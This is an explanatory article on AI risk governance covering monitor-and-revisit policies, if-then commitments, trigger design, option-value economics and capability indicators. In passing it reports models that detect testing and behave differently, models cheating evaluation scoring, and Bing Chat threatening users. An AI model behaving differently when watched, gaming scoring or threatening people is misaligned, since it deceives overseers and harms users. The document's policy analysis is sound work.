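# Monitor-and-revisit policies and if-then commitments in AI risk governance

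## What monitor-and-revisit policies and if-then commitments are

A monitor-and-revisit policy is a decision not to restrict something now, with a promise to watch the evidence and reconsider. In 2024, for example, NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, wrote that there was "not sufficient evidence" on the risks of freely downloadable AI models to conclude either that the government should restrict them or that it never should. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence on particular dangers, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the comparison warranted it. AI companies make a related promise, called an if-then commitment. If a model has a stated capability, the company must have stated protections in place, and it delays the model if they are not ready.

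A monitor-and-revisit policy leaves the technology unrestricted until an official acts, whereas an if-then commitment, at least in its original form, holds the model back until the company acts.

Both usually concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as any existing model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters the model uses to turn inputs into outputs. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies, make users install a fix, or stop someone from retraining the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. So a government that waits for an open-weight model to cause harm can only restrict later models.

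Capability evaluations test what a model can do and are the usual way to judge whether it is near a threshold. Some are multiple-choice questions about biology, and others are controlled trials that compare novices with and without a model's help. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

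Companies set out their if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks, published policies on which model capabilities call for which protections. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks published by then. It found that nine contained capability thresholds and nine contained conditions for halting a deployment, but these were not the same nine. The Korean company Naver's framework had halting conditions but no capability thresholds, and the coding company Magic's had the reverse.

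### The seven parts of a complete conditional policy

Gaps like these are easier to see against a full specimen. Suppose a ministry adopted the following clause, which is invented:

> The ministry will not restrict open-weight models for now. Every three months, the national testing institute will give the leading closed models the same 200 laboratory troubleshooting problems. If any model solves 120 or more, the minister must, within 60 days, require a government safety test for any model that scores this high before its developer may publish the weights. Alongside this clause, the ministry publishes its reasons for waiting and for choosing 120.

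The institute tests closed models, whose weights developers keep private, to get early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. NTIA pointed out that closed models' current capabilities are a good guide to this. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

The clause has seven parts. The table shows what the ministry would still be promising if its drafters left any one of them out.

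| Part | In the invented clause | What the ministry promises without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator (the thing measured) | Problems solved out of 200 | To act if models become "dangerous", a word everyone will define when the time comes |
| Threshold (the value at which something must change) | 120 | To collect scores; a jump from 70 to 150 obliges nobody to do anything |
| Monitor (whoever measures, with the means to do so) | The testing institute, every three months | To act on a score that may never exist |
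| Response (the action due) | A government test before release | To do something at 120; a press statement would be enough |
| Actor with authority | The minister | That the test will become compulsory, with each department free to wait for another |
| Deadline | 60 days | To require the test eventually, perhaps after the weights are already public |
| Written record of the reasoning | Published reasons for waiting and for the number | The same action, but nobody can later tell whether new evidence undermines the choice of 120 |

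A trigger consists of an indicator, a threshold and a rule for deciding whether the threshold has been met. The rule is easy to forget. The invented clause leaves a small gap because it does not specify whether a model that solves 121 problems on its best attempt but 112 on average has met the threshold.

The missing parts also cause problems at different times. Anyone who reads the policy can see that a threshold or response is missing, but often can't see that a monitor is missing, because the policy may name an institute that has no staff. A missing written record causes problems when a new minister asks why the ministry chose to wait, rather than on the day the trigger fires.

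*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the figures for a case of a missing threshold in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs of a simulated cyberattack. OpenAI rated the model "High" under its framework, added safeguards, and opened an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs, but Anthropic's published policy had no cyber threshold, so the result did not require any precautions. Anthropic could still take precautions on other grounds. Neither company could have copied an agreed figure from elsewhere, because nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds for severe AI risk, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports.

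### Four positions that are easily confused

A ministry could take any of four positions on open-weight models. People mix up three of them because all three leave the models unrestricted today.

It could restrict now by requiring the government test from tomorrow, whatever the scores show. It could restrict on a defined trigger by adopting the clause above. It could revisit without a defined trigger by announcing that it will follow developments and reconsider the question if the evidence warrants it. Or it could do nothing and make no promises.

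These differ in what would count as breaking the promise. A ministry with the defined trigger has broken its word if a model scores 130 and there is no testing rule on the sixty-first day. Anyone who knows the score and the date can check. A ministry that promised to revisit without a defined trigger can hardly break its word, because officials who read a few papers each year and change nothing have arguably done what they said. In practice, this position can become indistinguishable from doing nothing. But the ministry has still conceded in public that some evidence would justify a restriction, and it may train people and gather data that a ministry doing nothing would lack.

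A defined trigger does not guarantee caution either. If models already solve 150 of the 200 problems, a threshold of 120 amounts to restricting now with a 60-day delay, while a threshold of 200 is close to doing nothing. How cautious a trigger is depends on how its threshold compares with the level at which models become dangerous, which is often unknown. This uncertainty is the best argument for revisiting without a trigger, because adopting a bad threshold can be worse than admitting that no good one exists yet. After more than two years of running its own if-then commitments, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

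A monitor-and-revisit policy may or may not have a defined trigger. An if-then commitment has one by definition, but a company that describes the triggering capability too vaguely is in effect revisiting its policy without a defined trigger.

### Sunset clauses, review clauses and compute cut-offs

Some older legal devices resemble these promises. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* defines a sunset clause as a provision that gives a law an expiry date, so that Parliament can decide on its merits again after a fixed period. The clause takes effect on a set date, regardless of the evidence. A restriction with a sunset clause lapses unless legislators act, whereas under a monitor-and-revisit policy the activity stays unrestricted unless officials act.

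Because of that difference in default, sunset clauses pressure lawmakers to act in a way that deferrals do not. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes US state laws that automatically end a public agency unless lawmakers act on the findings of a review. In the 2024–2025 cycle, the Texas commission that conducts these reviews examined 13 state bodies, and the legislature enacted three quarters of the commission's proposed funding and statutory changes. The threat of expiry plausibly explains this high share, though the figures alone do not rule out the quality of the proposals as the reason.

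A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause. It requires someone to examine a law or decision by a certain date, but it does not require any change, whatever the examiner finds. A monitor-and-revisit policy that has a date but no threshold is a review clause. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* argues that drafters should combine sunset and review clauses, because a sunset clause is an effective safeguard only if it is well drafted and comes with a substantive review.

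Training-compute thresholds determine which developers a rule covers. They are the measures most likely to be mistaken for triggers, because they are numbers and the law attaches consequences to them. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A company that trains a model past a threshold comes under duties that already exist, but this does not show that the danger has grown or that the duties should change.

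A model's size is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. NTIA accepted compute figures only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and gave an example of how quickly such measures become outdated. Executive Order 14110 had defined the models of concern partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, was too small to meet that definition, but it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on several benchmarks.

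### Karnofsky's account of the if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, is the standard account of the company version. Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind the first frontier safety frameworks. Under the commitments he describes, once a model has some capability X, which he calls a tripwire, the developer must put a matching set of protections Y in place and hold back deployment, development or both until Y is ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could in principle enforce them.

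Karnofsky's worked example concerns advice on weapons. The tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious person, step by step, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and he imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

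Asking amateurs to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, would settle whether a model has reached the tripwire, but nobody will run that experiment. Evaluators can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions that a competent adviser would have to get right. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't establish whether a model is near it. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, so that the trigger fires before the model reaches the dangerous level.

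Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments is that people can agree on them while disagreeing about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year will think the commitment will soon force companies to build serious protections, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the same commitment to require only some tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the same point about government planning, where officials can decide in advance who will act and how once a threshold is crossed, without forecasting when that will happen.

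The bargain is less even than it sounds, because a buffer makes the trigger fire early and the sceptic may have to pay for protections against a capability that the model does not have. The disagreement also shifts from when the capability will arrive to whether it has arrived. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can themselves block coordinated action. Still, an if-then commitment gives the two sides something they can test, unlike an argument about dates.

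In his December follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves if-then commitments for risks where the protections are hard to build. If a quick, cheap measure would remove most of a risk, developers should take it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, so no conditional commitment is needed. He also looks for risks with at least a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion.

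Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges several limits of if-then commitments. The science was barely a year old when he wrote, and he warned that many of the tests and protections of 2024 could look ill-conceived within another year or two. No evaluation can fully rule out a tripwire capability, because better prompting or further training may bring out what the testers missed. If-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, and foreseen risks better than unforeseen ones. Karnofsky did not take a side on open-weight models, because a risk might be grave enough to justify tighter safeguards on closed models but not grave enough to justify giving up the benefits of open release.

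Karnofsky's largest reservation was about voluntary promises, which he did not expect to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Until then, a careful company might hold back while a careless one pressed ahead, so he allowed for an escape clause, which lets a company set aside its commitment in stated circumstances. His sample wording would release a company if a rival that kept no such commitments came close to building more capable models.

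How much that provision weakens the commitment was later disputed. In February 2026 Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the model, as he saw it, had never included getting responsible developers to slow down alone. A reader quoted the 2024 form in the comments and found it odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Karnofsky replied that his writing on the subject had always relied on policy action to bring about a pause and had generally discussed escape clauses. Both can cite the 2024 paper, because the sentence that defines the form contains no exception, but a much later passage on limitations describes an escape clause as something that early voluntary commitments "can contain".

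## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

A ministry that leaves a technology unrestricted while it gathers evidence is betting that it will learn something that could change its mind and that it will be able to act on what it learns. If it is right about both, waiting can be better than restricting now or never restricting, but if it is wrong about either, it has in effect chosen never to restrict.

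### Option value

Economists use the term option value for what someone gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. A government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't restore a flooded valley if people later come to prize it. So it should sometimes leave the valley alone even though flooding looks slightly better on today's estimates. This is true even if the government isn't averse to risk, as long as it has a real prospect of learning something useful and only one of its options is irreversible.

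The argument favours leaving an AI technology unrestricted if officials will probably learn how dangerous it is and can still withdraw it afterwards. If they can't withdraw it, the argument favours holding it back. This is why people on both sides of the AI debate can say they want to wait, some before restricting a technology and others before releasing it.

### A worked example

Whether to wait depends heavily on the ministry's own competence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Leaving a technology unrestricted brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The technology has a 0.15 probability of being dangerous, in which case it causes harm of 200 in the second period.

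A ministry with perfect monitoring would collect 10 in the first period, then leave the technology free if it was safe and restrict it if it was not. The expected value is 10 + 0.85 × 10 = 18.5. Real monitoring misses things, so let q be the chance that, if the technology is dangerous, the ministry detects the danger and acts in time. Each failure turns a second-period result of 0 into 10 − 200 = −190. Since the technology is dangerous with probability 0.15, the possibility of failure lowers the expected value by 28.5(1 − q). If monitoring costs 1, the policy's expected value is 18.5 − 28.5(1 − q) − 1.

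| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 20 − 0.15 × 200 | −10 |
| Restrict now | No benefit, no harm | 0 |
| Monitor well (q = 0.81) | 18.5 − 28.5 × 0.19 − 1 | about 12 |
| Monitor badly (q = 0.1) | 18.5 − 28.5 × 0.9 − 1 | about −8 |
| Promise to monitor, but spend nothing and detect nothing (q = 0) | 18.5 − 28.5 | −10 |

Monitoring and restricting now have equal value when q is about 0.39. The bottom row has the same value as the top row, regardless of what the ministry calls its policy.

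Because q is the chance of detecting the danger multiplied by the chance of then acting in time, a good testing institute can't make up for a hesitant minister. If both chances are 90 percent, q is the 0.81 in the table. With the same institute but only a 40 percent chance of action, q is 0.36, and the ministry would have done better to restrict at the start.

The break-even figure also overstates the case for monitoring, because it compares monitoring only with restricting now. The harm in this example arrives only in the second period, so the ministry could leave the technology unrestricted for one period and then restrict it regardless of the evidence. That plan is worth 10 and requires no monitoring. Monitoring beats it only if q is above about 0.74.

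False alarms narrow the margin further. If the ministry wrongly restricts a safe technology with probability f, it loses another 8.5 × f on average. At q = 0.81, a false-alarm rate of one in four reduces the value of monitoring from 12 to about 10, no better than letting the permission run out. Still, the ministry loses 10 from a false alarm and 190 from a missed danger, so it should tolerate many false alarms to avoid one miss.

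Irreversibility lowers the policy's value more. Suppose that in half the cases where the ministry detects the danger and acts, the technology has already spread too far to withdraw. The effective q falls from 0.81 to about 0.4, and the policy is worth only 0.5. If withdrawal is impossible, as with published model weights, monitoring after release is worth −11, because the ministry pays to watch a harm it can't stop. It could instead delay the release for one period, study the technology, and allow it in the second period if no danger appears. With the same q of 0.81, that is worth about 2. The ministry gives up the first period's benefit but gets the evidence while it can still act on it. This assumes that officials can learn as much from a technology nobody is using yet as from one in use, which is the main point on which the economists disagree.

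### Rules and harms can both be hard to undo

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but does not know what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

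Some technologies have proved easier to correct than others. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, contrasts ozone-depleting refrigerants and leaded petrol, both of which governments managed to replace, with petrol cars and light-water nuclear reactors. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer, but the US navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines. That led private companies to invest in the same design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind.

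Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes are also hard to change once officials and companies have adapted to them, and that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A badly drafted statute may therefore outlast the problem it was meant to solve. But some rules are much easier to amend than others. If Congress lets an agency define which models a law covers, the agency can update the definition without a new statute, although voters then have less direct control over it.

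Waiting can also close off choices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the governor's request, draws this lesson from the internet, where early technical decisions persisted after their risks had become apparent. A ministry that defers has to ask whether the rule or the harm would be harder to reverse. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, so a detailed statute might well be harder to reverse than the chatbot's harm. With open weights, the harm is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies, while a legislature can repeal a testing requirement.

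### What the economic models conclude

Three recent models of AI regulation reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. Each sector chooses between the two. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. A planner who wants the best result for society starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, then adds the others as each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

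Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. They also assume damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50 percent chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability from 20 percent to about 8. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and a short delay matters less when the later gains are large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

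In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set time and letting the other sectors adopt it freely. They also warn that nobody knows the values of the parameters, so the figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

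The case for delay also assumes, as Acemoglu and Lensman do for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. When he drops that assumption, the chance of spotting a harm rises with use, so a government that holds the technology back learns nothing. If adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning then becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

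In Gans's model, a dangerous technology does harm from the first period onwards. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the benefit is 10 per period, the harm is 200 and later periods count as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of danger is below 5 percent. Full adoption in the first period would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, so a planner who can learn from it should accept a chance of up to about 9.5 percent. The 15 percent in the worked example would still be too high. Deferral looked so good in that example partly because the first period was harmless by assumption.

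When adoption is irreversible, Gans's advice depends on the planner's starting beliefs. A planner who expects the benefits to outweigh the harms should be somewhat more cautious than one who can't learn. A pessimistic planner who would otherwise allow nothing may do better to permit a little use as an experiment.

Whether to learn from pre-release tests or from real use depends on the risk. Gans accepts that pre-release tests work well for drugs and building materials, but he thinks they miss effects that appear only as people change their behaviour. For example, AI might demotivate pupils at first and help them later through personal tuition, and a short trial would catch only the first effect. But for help with biological weapons, learning from real use would mean waiting for an attack. Tests with harmless stand-ins, of the kind Karnofsky describes, are the only acceptable option for that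 risk, even though they are a poor substitute for real evidence.

A limited release is a middle step between laboratory testing and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that expects its product to do less harm than the rest of society expects. In their model, the best policy has two stages. The regulator first either allows release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such a trial. The trial is valuable when uncertainty is high and the regulator can still withdraw the product, so it would not work for a model whose weights the trial users could copy and publish.

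Guerreiro and colleagues also find that taxing the harm is not enough, because a developer who does not believe the harm will happen does not expect to pay the tax, and the regulator can't see what the developer believes. The same problem weakens the case for relying on liability if developers are systematically more optimistic than the public. Gans's paper about the direction of innovation finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than banning a technology beforehand, but its model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the danger.

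All three approaches assume that once the danger is known, the planner immediately does whatever is best. This assumption matters more for real deferrals than any of the differences between the approaches. None of the models includes an agency that lacks the staff to run the tests, or a minister who reads the results and does nothing. In the terms of the worked example, they describe how q depends on the flow of evidence and take the chance of action to be 100 percent.

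### The case against early rules

Opponents of early regulation can point to past failures to predict how technology would develop. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress passed it to regulate home taping, but the personal computer soon made the act mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading reasoning model, R1. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the cut-off.

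Rules can also do great harm unnoticed, because nobody sees the benefits they prevent. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear electricity would have prevented. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage invention: Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. While many of AI's harms are still conjecture, Gans notes that numerous studies have already measured its benefits, especially for workers with less skill or experience.

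If the harms of a technology show up only in use, a government that bans it will also never collect the evidence that would justify lifting the ban, and officials can go on believing that they averted a disaster. A government that allows the technology will at least find out whether it is harmful. Restraint in one country also does not necessarily make the world safer. Winter and Bullock expect research to continue in authoritarian states whatever democracies do, and they add that powerful AI might help to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

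This is a strong case against detailed rules that are hard to amend, and against banning things that a government could allow now and withdraw later. It is much weaker where the harm is irreversible, because a government that allowed the activity would discover the harm too late to undo it. The difficulty of prediction is also a reason for caution, since officials who can't foresee which harms will occur can't foresee that they will be mild. Winter and Bullock, who mostly accept the case against early rules, observe that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, however badly governments regulated nuclear power stations.

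### How much evidence a restriction needs

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition of their report, which the California report quotes, described the danger of acting early more mildly, saying the measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". It also warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk afterwards.

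The worked example requires much less than "conclusive" evidence. In the second period, the ministry stands to gain 10 by leaving the technology free and to lose 200 if it is dangerous, so it should restrict once the probability of danger exceeds 10/200, or 5 percent. If the possible harm were 20, the threshold would be 50 percent. The amount of proof a government should demand therefore varies with how much would be lost by restricting a safe technology and by leaving a dangerous one free.

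The same arithmetic shows when a lack of evidence is reassuring. The ministry starts with a 15 percent probability of danger. If its monitor would detect 81 percent of dangers and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3 percent and the ministry can leave the technology unrestricted. If the monitor would detect only 10 percent, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 14 percent, and the ministry should still restrict the technology.

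Many critics of AI regulation ask for much more than a 5 percent chance. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, took a more limited position, asking for "a high evidentiary standard" where the policy is "highly committal".

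Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased towards making AI look safe. Companies choose what to disclose. For instance, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent, so a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues add that the article did not disclose that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies. Such ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

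The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. If a registration rule turns out to be unnecessary, some companies will have done unneeded paperwork. Of the 15 process measures they propose, they found that only one, a government AI institute, was fully in place in the United States in February 2025. California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

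In the worked example, a substantive rule means restricting now, and a process rule raises q. Someone who rejects both for lack of evidence keeps q near zero and has in effect chosen never to restrict. The argument is weakest in its estimate of the burden. Registration is cheap, but the list also includes independent risk assessments, which can be expensive. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do most of this work voluntarily.

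The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to gather more. Several of them had signed the 2024 article. The California report, which has some of the same contributors, counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, on the grounds that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the great harm it would cause. It still tells policymakers to focus on marginal risk. How much proof a costly restriction needs is still in dispute, as is whether governments that keep asking for evidence will pay to collect it.

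### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost anything to build the capacity to regulate well later. They call this radical optionality. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it would take, that such a technology would need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. If the last assumption is right, a ministry that starts hiring only when the danger appears will be too late.

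Most of their measures would raise q: reports from developers to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and better pay for technical staff. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also favour tighter security against theft of model weights, since a government can't restrict a model that someone has already stolen.

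They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still be worth its cost, given what is at stake. Taken literally, that would justify nearly any programme and would not help a ministry choose between two. The worked example is more useful because it sets a limit on spending. In it, monitoring with q at 0.81 is worth about 13 before its cost is subtracted, so a ministry whose only alternative is to restrict now should pay up to about 13 for it. A ministry that could instead leave the technology free for one period and then restrict it, a plan worth 10, should pay at most about 3. Monitoring costs only 1 in the example, well below both limits, which supports generous spending within them.

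Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their measures give officials information without giving them power over companies. Information and staff make officials more likely to detect a danger, but someone still has to decide when to act on it. Winter and Bullock would have governments act when it becomes clear that regulation is needed, and they concede that people may disagree about when that is. They mention if-then rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, but they do not propose a specific trigger.

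## Writing a trigger that can be tested

A government or company has to choose which danger to watch for before it can choose an indicator and a threshold. It must also decide who judges whether a model has reached the threshold, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Most companies have named the dangers, but few have quantified them.

### Choosing the danger

In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a tripwire capability. Two were described above, that protections are hard to build and that the damage without them would be very large. There must also be a plausible account of how the capability would cause harm beyond the risks society already faces, and the description must be specific enough to design a test from. Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, which for Karnofsky mostly means something human experts can already do and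 a remote worker could do through a computer.

He estimates the damage after accounting for society's response, which rules out some familiar worries. For example, AI could be very useful for fraud, but early cases might lead banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same AI, before losses became enormous.

One of Karnofsky's six candidates is AI that dramatically increases how many people a professional campaign can persuade per dollar. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing some volunteers conventional campaign material, giving others an AI-run conversation, and comparing how the two groups plan to vote. The right response to a positive result is less clear. Karnofsky suggests that it might sometimes be best to let everyone use the model for persuasion, so that people who break the rules gain no special advantage.

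Another candidate trigger is AI that can do all the work of a leading AI company's main research teams for a similar cost, or that makes AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. The response to this trigger is clearer, since Karnofsky would want very strong security against theft of such a model, but testing for it is harder because research can take months to show results.

Karnofsky calls the list a sketch, and nobody had yet published an in-depth risk analysis for any of the six. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

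### What to measure

Six kinds of indicator are available, and a determined developer can distort nearly all of them.

| Indicator | How officials measure it | How someone can game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer reports the operations used in training | Split the training between companies, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Better methods get the same capability from fewer operations |
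| Capability evaluations | Testers set the model tasks and score the results | Test a weak version, or train the model on similar tasks | Models reach the top of the scale, or new tools get more out of an old model |
| Incidents | Companies, victims and journalists report harms | Define "incident" narrowly, or keep quiet | Reporting habits and the number of users change |
| Breadth of use | The developer counts users, queries or downloads | Split one product into several | One user starts running thousands of AI agents |
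| Expert judgement | A panel votes or estimates a probability | Pick a friendly panel or a narrow question | The members' knowledge ages |
| Calendar date | Anyone can check it | Hold a review that changes nothing | A fixed interval covers more change as progress speeds up |

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Training compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer decides how much to use before the model exists, but it is also the least direct measure of danger. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. Three years after legislators set a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer just under it could train a model that would originally have taken about 8 × 10²⁶. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers, which a limit on training does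 not count. Compute is useful for choosing which models to test, as NTIA concluded, but officials who used it as a trigger would have to keep lowering the limit.

Capability evaluations come later and measure something much closer to the danger. They also take a lot of work, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows. METR estimates how long skilled professionals take to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a professional needs, and the model usually finishes much faster.

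After the runs, METR's staff look for cases in which the model cheated the scoring, and they check that it had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. A developer that wanted a low score could set a small budget. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Tests also become unreliable as models improve. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

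Incidents are the most convincing evidence, but they appear later than other kinds. They suit harms made up of many small cases, such as fraud, because officials can still respond after the first ones. With a biological weapon, the first incident could be the catastrophe. Incident counts also need to be compared with breadth of use. If a chatbot's users triple and reports of harm double, total harm has grown but the average user is safer than before. Breadth of use also gives early warning of harms that depend on scale, but it is a poor guide to a danger that needs only one user.

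Expert judgement can cover dangers for which nobody has a test. To use it as a trigger, a ministry would have to fix the panel, the question and the required majority in advance. Otherwise the ministry could keep consulting experts until it got the answer it wanted. A calendar date can also serve as a trigger and requires no judgement, but it takes effect whether or not anything has happened.

These indicators work better together than alone. A ministry might use compute to choose which models to test, make an evaluation result the trigger, monitor incidents for anything the evaluation missed, and set a deadline for reviewing the whole arrangement.

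### How early the trigger has to fire

A buffer has to cover the decision lag, which is the time between the first measurable sign of a risk and a response being in force. The faster the indicator is growing, the larger the buffer has to be.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons double about 3.3 times (12 / 3.6) during a 12-month decision lag, which is roughly tenfold growth. The trigger must therefore be set at about a tenth of the level of concern. In general, the trigger should equal the level of concern divided by 2 to the power of (decision lag / doubling time).

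| Decision lag | Trigger as a share of the level of concern, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 74% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1% | 9% |

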